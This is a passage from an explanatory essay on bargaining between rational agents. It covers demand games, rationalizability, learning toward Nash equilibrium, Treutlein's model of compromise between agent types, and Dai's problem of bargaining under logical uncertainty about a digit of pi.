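| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

A should demand 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. But if B also holds the second set of beliefs, about A, then B demands 7 too and both get nothing. As with the updateless agents in Chicken, neither miscalculated, but each gave a probability of only 0.1 to what the other did.

In this game, demanding 7 is better than demanding 5 if A thinks B is more than 2.5 times as likely to ask for 3 as for 5. Demanding 3 is better than either if A thinks a clash is too likely. A safeguard that gave each agent 1 unit after a clash would lower that ratio from 2.5 to 2. In the lopsided game, where A gets 3 after a clash, A should demand 7 rather than 5 if it thinks B is more likely to ask for 3 than for 5. An agent that gets more after a clash can make a high demand with less confidence that the other will make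 a low one.

These calculations assume that the agents' decisions aren't linked, so A can use the same probabilities whatever it demands.

*Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and specially built Bayesian agents of this kind in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, but other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. Those games had several players and unfolded over time, so a rejection may have been less damaging than a clash between A and B.

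### A reason to stay out of equilibrium

Two demands of 7 are not a Nash equilibrium, since either agent would have done better to ask for 3. Standard bargaining theory predicts that rational agents will avoid such outcomes, but DiGiovanni thinks this prediction is wrong for agents that can make conditional commitments. They have so many programs to choose from that each will be uncertain about the other's choice, and they may not want to remove this uncertainty before they commit.

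Suppose A can find out B's demand before making its own. If B's demand stays the same, A can always ask for exactly what B leaves. A then expects 4.8 units instead of 3.5 with the first set of beliefs in the table, and 6.2 instead of 4.9 with the second, a gain of 1.3 units in both cases.

But B may demand more from an agent that looks, as in the server example. Let r be the probability that B notices A looking and demands 7 as a result. Looking is then worth 3r + 4.8(1 − r) with the first set of beliefs, which is more than 3.5 only if r is below about 0.72. With the second set, looking is better only if r is below about 0.41. The optimistic agent has more to lose by looking, and it is also the one that will demand 7 if it doesn't look.

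If A looks and finds that B is demanding 7, A asks for 3. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the worst of the efficient ones for A. DiGiovanni makes the general point that an agent that learns enough for the equilibrium prediction to make sense may end up in a worse equilibrium than it could have hoped for. He knows of no standard argument for Nash equilibrium that accounts for this incentive not to learn.

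Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a version of Nash equilibrium for agents with private information. A might not know how much B values the units, for example, but it would know what B would demand at each valuation. DiGiovanni considers this an improvement, but it still assumes that A knows B's strategy, which is what A is uncertain about here.

### What rationality alone rules out

Economists doubted predictions of equilibrium play long before anyone applied the idea to programs. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argued that a player who doesn't know what the others have chosen is rational if a consistent set of beliefs supports its choice, even if that choice turns out not to be the best reply to what the others did. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the same idea independently.

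*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* defines rationalizable strategies for two players. A strategy is justifiable if it is the best choice under some belief about the other player's strategy. It is rationalizable if that belief gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves justifiable by beliefs that meet the same condition, and so on without end. These are the strategies that players might choose if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on.

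In the demand game, A can justify demanding 7 as follows:

1. A expects B to ask for 3.
2. A thinks B will ask for 3 because B expects A to demand 7.
3. A thinks B expects this because B thinks A expects B to ask for 3.
4. The same two expectations then justify each other at every further level.

B can use the same argument, with the roles reversed, to justify demanding 7. Both agents can therefore be rational, know that the other is rational, and still clash.

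*Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* discusses Bernheim and Pearce's result that players whose rationality is common knowledge will choose strategies that survive a process of elimination. The process removes any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, then repeats the test on what is left. In the lopsided demand game with whole-number demands from 0 to 10, it removes A's demand for 0, because A gets at least 3 by asking for 10, but it removes no other demand.

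Playing outside equilibrium isn't always harmful. In one of Bernheim's examples, two players have four strategies each, and the only Nash equilibrium gives them 3 each. A's first strategy is the best reply to B's third, which is the best reply to A's third. That is the best reply to B's first, which is the best reply to A's first. This circle of beliefs makes these four strategies rationalizable. Players who use only these strategies are in effect trying to outguess each other, and if they are equally good at it, each expects 3.5. But in the demand game, if both agents guess wrong, they can lose everything.

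Pearce also questioned the argument that a player can work out the other's choice by imagining itself in the other's position. This works only if the other player has exactly one rational choice, which the argument assumes without justification. A can imagine being B and still find that B could reasonably demand 3, 5 or 7.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri considered a stronger condition in 1995, that the players' beliefs about each other's strategies are common knowledge. She argued that this is implausible and doesn't guarantee correct expectations if the beliefs are inconsistent to begin with. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units, and each plans to ask for 7 because it expects the other to ask for 3. Then each learns what the other believes. They now see that their demands will clash, but not which of them should change its mind. If both do, they both ask for 3 and waste 4 units.

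DiGiovanni draws on this literature to recommend studying agents as individuals who make decisions under uncertainty. He quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who wrote in 1996 that agents need no special rules of rationality when an outcome depends on more than one of them. On this view, each agent treats what the others do as another fact about an uncertain world, like the weather.

Neither Stalnaker's description nor rationalizability fits linked choices. Rationalizability compares all of A's actions using the same belief about what B will do, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it leaves only defection, even when A faces an exact copy of itself.

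DiGiovanni's approach also leaves the designer to find the probabilities. He suggests looking at what makes some strategies stand out and which beliefs competition would favor, and he accepts that this is hard. Equilibrium can still serve as one hypothesis about B. Bernheim himself thought players would probably follow a Nash equilibrium if they had agreed on it beforehand, even without a binding contract, but A and B have no such agreement.

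### Learning what to expect

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the best-known argument that rational agents will reach equilibrium despite being uncertain about each other's strategies. Two players repeat a game forever. Each starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply to them. If each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the other's actual strategy, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

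*Fixed points in mortal population games* describes the grain-of-truth condition as very strict and notes that learning fails without it. Suppose each agent in a repeated demand game is certain that the other will give in within ten rounds, but both plan to hold out for twenty. After ten rounds, each has seen something it considered impossible and can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe next. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) examined a related condition behind the convergence result, that the players agree at the start on which events are possible. Their own proof of convergence led them to doubt that the result was relevant.

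Even if the players converge, they reach an equilibrium of the repeated game, which may not settle how to divide the units. A could demand 7 and B 3 in every round, or they could take turns getting 7. Bernheim had already objected to using repetition to explain equilibrium in a single game. If the players know they will meet again, they are playing a different, larger game.

DiGiovanni accepts that agents can learn a lot from each other's past behavior, but argues that the record doesn't determine what they should believe about the decision they now face. Say A has seen B ask for 3 seven times, 5 twice and 7 once. If A treats these frequencies as probabilities, it has the second set of beliefs in the table and should demand 7. But suppose B asked for 3 only when it already knew that its opponent had demanded 7. Then only the other three cases are relevant. They suggest that B will demand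 5 with probability 2/3 and 7 with probability 1/3, so A should demand 5.

B's past behavior also depended on its beliefs about its opponents at the time, which have probably changed since. The stakes may have been lower then, or B may have been able to rely on institutions that are missing now. DiGiovanni doesn't see how A should extrapolate from such a record.

He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that rational agents can predict each other by looking at their own reasoning. He thinks it more realistic that rational agents form several clusters, and that similarity alone lets an agent accurately predict only the others in its own cluster.

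Bernheim illustrated this difficulty with Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York but can't communicate. Two natives will go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists will go to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows where the other would normally go, neither place is the obvious choice.

Clusters can still help an agent that isn't sure which cluster the other agent belongs to. Suppose that B belongs to A's cluster with probability c, in which case it will make the same demand as A. If B is outside the cluster, A uses the second set of beliefs about B's demand. A then expects 4.5 + 0.5c from demanding 5 and 4.9(1 − c) from demanding 7, so it should demand 5 if c is above about 0.07. If the probabilities in that second set were instead 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, c would have to be above about 0.24.

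A last defense of equilibrium models is that real agents seem to behave as the models predict. DiGiovanni thinks this claim is false, or at least needs evidence, since people often depart from such models even in games much simpler than choosing among conditional commitments.

### Not knowing what the other agent wants

So far, A has known what B wants but not what B will do. Distant agents that rely on similarity may not even know who else exists. Treutlein therefore sorts agents into types by what they value and what they can do. Each agent knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the types of the others.

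Take a large population with two types, and let q be the probability that an agent gives to any other agent being of the other type. If everyone compromises, each agent of the other type does something for this agent's goal, worth G. But each agent of its own type now does less for that goal, which costs L. In Treutlein's model, the agent gains from the compromise if

qG ≥ (1 − q)L.

For example, if G is 5 and L is 2, q must be at least 2/7 (about 0.29). An agent that is certain everyone shares its goal has nobody to trade with, and one that thinks the other type is rare has little to gain.

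This condition leaves out the agent's own sacrifice, which is negligible in a large population. When there are only two agents, the sacrifice counts in full, and the condition becomes qG ≥ L + (1 − q)L. With the same numbers, q has to be at least 4/7, so two agents that aren't sure they want different things need more confidence before they compromise than agents in a large population do.

Uncertainty about how others reason has a similar effect. Treutlein shows that when agents doubt that everyone else's decisions are linked to theirs, each type counts only in proportion to the chance that its members are linked. Suppose q is 1/2, and an agent thinks 80 percent of its own type are linked to it but only 30 percent of the other type are. The gain from joining is 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.75 and the loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent should stay out. It would have joined if it had thought 80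 percent of each type were linked to it.

How quickly the gains shrink as q falls depends on how the agents benefit from resources. Treutlein first assumes that spending s units on a goal is worth √s to those who hold it. Each agent has one unit to spend, and both types assign the same probability q to the other. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each agent spends a share

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

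of its unit on the other type's goal. This is a half when q is 1/2, but only a tenth when q is 1/4.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong called this effect a "double decrease". When q is small, the square root of that share is roughly q, so each agent of the other type produces a benefit of about q. But the agent receiving this benefit assigns a probability of only q to such agents existing, so its expected benefit is about q².

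Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, under which the first units spent on a goal are worth much more than later ones. An agent can then gain a lot even from a partner who spends little on its goal. The table gives the gains from compromise as a percentage of what each type could expect without it, calculated from Treutlein's formulas:

| Probability q of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, 1 billion units |
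|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

An agent that gives its potential partner a probability of 1/10 can almost ignore that partner if returns are square-root, but it would give up a substantial gain by doing so if returns are logarithmic and there are a billion units.

One type may also be more common than the other. Treutlein adopts Harsanyi and Selten's version of the Nash solution, which weights each type's gain by its prior probability. This prevents a type from getting more just by being split into two types with the same goal and options. In an example where the types have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, they would get 0.75 and 0.25 without a compromise, and about 0.92 and 0.39 with one.

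These weights only work if the agents share a prior. They must have started with the same probabilities and differ only because each has since learned its own type. Treutlein warns that the analysis might fail without this assumption. He also leaves out uncertainty about which bargaining rule the other agents will use.

### When a digit of pi decides who has something to offer

It is harder to say what a shared prior should contain when agents are uncertain about mathematics. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, even though the answer is already fixed. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, and an agent can sometimes remove it just by calculating for longer.

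Dai asked what this means for bargaining in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). In the example, agent A wants only paperclips and agent B wants only staples. A powerful being has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and has therefore given A control of a universe that could contain either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, it would have given B control of a universe that could contain either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. A checks the calculation and gets the same answer.

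B now asks A to hand over the universe. B argues that before A knew the digit, A would have wanted each agent to promise to give control to the other. Those promises would have given A a 1/2 chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 1/2 chance of 10¹⁰.

#### The case for sharing

An updateless agent pays $100 after losing a coin toss because paying was part of the best policy from its prior. The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that it should do the same when the "coin" is a digit of pi. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face this choice. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Deciding whether the program will pay if asked amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other. An AI that gives both possibilities a probability of 1/2 should accept,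 so it should write a program that pays even after proving that it has lost.

If the AI would keep the money when it faced the choice itself, it would want its successor to follow a different decision theory from its own. Dai used a similar argument against keeping the universe. If A had heard about the arrangement before it could calculate the digit, it would apparently have benefited from turning itself into an agent that would share.

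#### The case for keeping everything

The opposing argument is that once A knows it has control, no promise from B can be worth anything to it. Only the agent with control can provide the 10²⁰ units of what the other agent wants, and only that other agent can benefit from them.

A participant in the discussion under Dai's post added that to coordinate, agents need to set aside only the knowledge they don't share. A and B both know the digit, so they don't need to reason as if they didn't. The participant also said that an agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of several possible situations it is in, whereas an agent that calculates the digit learns that one of the situations was never possible. A would therefore be giving up 10¹⁰ paperclips for the sake of a mathematically impossible situation.

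After Dai's reply about self-modification, the same participant admitted they no longer knew the right answer, and Dai said he was similarly unsure. The participant was troubled that knowing the digit seems to make the agents worse off, whatever the digit turns out to be.

Others tried to justify sharing without appealing to an impossible world. If many pairs of agents face problems like this one, the digit or fact will favor each side about half the time. An agent that always shares can then expect others to share with it in actual cases. The participant who had argued for keeping everything accepted this, but pointed out that it answers the question of how to divide many universes, while the original question was how to divide one.

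It is also unclear what B would have done if the digit had been even, because B would have had to check a false statement and find it true. One suggestion was that A should compare proof lengths and assume B would have shared if "the digit is even, therefore B shares" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, therefore B doesn't share". Dai asked why an agent should suffer just because a digit happened to have a very short proof.

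#### Where the bargaining starts

If A should share, it needs a permanent "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using after learning which are true. Dai asks how much mathematical knowledge this prior should leave out. Should A also honor a deal it would have made before it knew the first digit of pi, or before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2?

With Dai's numbers, the exact prior hardly matters, because A would have agreed to the exchange if it gave an even digit a probability above about one in ten billion. But suppose A could make 2 paperclips if it kept control, and B could have made 3 for A if the digit had been even. A would then have agreed only if it gave an even digit a probability above 0.4, so it should share if its prior is 0.5 but keep everything if its prior is 0.3. A designer who already knows that the digit is odd has a reason to give A the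 lower prior, so the two sides can also dispute the choice of prior.

One commenter suggested a limit based on how hard the fact is to work out. If a fact is so simple that the agent would have worked it out before it could make any commitment, there was never a time when it would have agreed to the deal. This rules out deals based on ignorance of 1 + 1 = 2. But it would also mean that A might owe B a universe only because A calculated slowly.

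If A should keep everything, it can bargain from what it currently knows and doesn't need a permanent logical prior. The agents then have to make any exchange binding before either calculates the digit. Each would gain by secretly calculating the digit first, because it could then agree only if the digit gave control to the other. An offer to exchange would therefore be a sign that the agent making it might already know the digit gives control to the other, and to be trusted, an agent would have to show that it hadn't done the calculation.

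*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a later attempt to formalize logical priors, using a variant of Dai's problem. Participants in the workshop, held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, eventually found an idea that seemed to work for that variant.

Dai also gave a more practical example, in which two people building an AI together must decide how much weight it should give to each person's wants. They could fix the weights now, or have the AI calculate them later with a bargaining rule, when it knows more about what is possible. Fixing them now could turn out badly for one of them, as the plain sum did for Bob, but waiting can also lead to a worse result. Suppose one person wants paperclips and the other wants staples. If they fixed equal weights before anyone knew the digit, the AI would make 10²⁰ of whichever item it could make more of. If they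 waited until the digit had given one of them control, and that person could keep control unless the two reached an agreement, the AI would make only 10¹⁰ of the item that person wanted.
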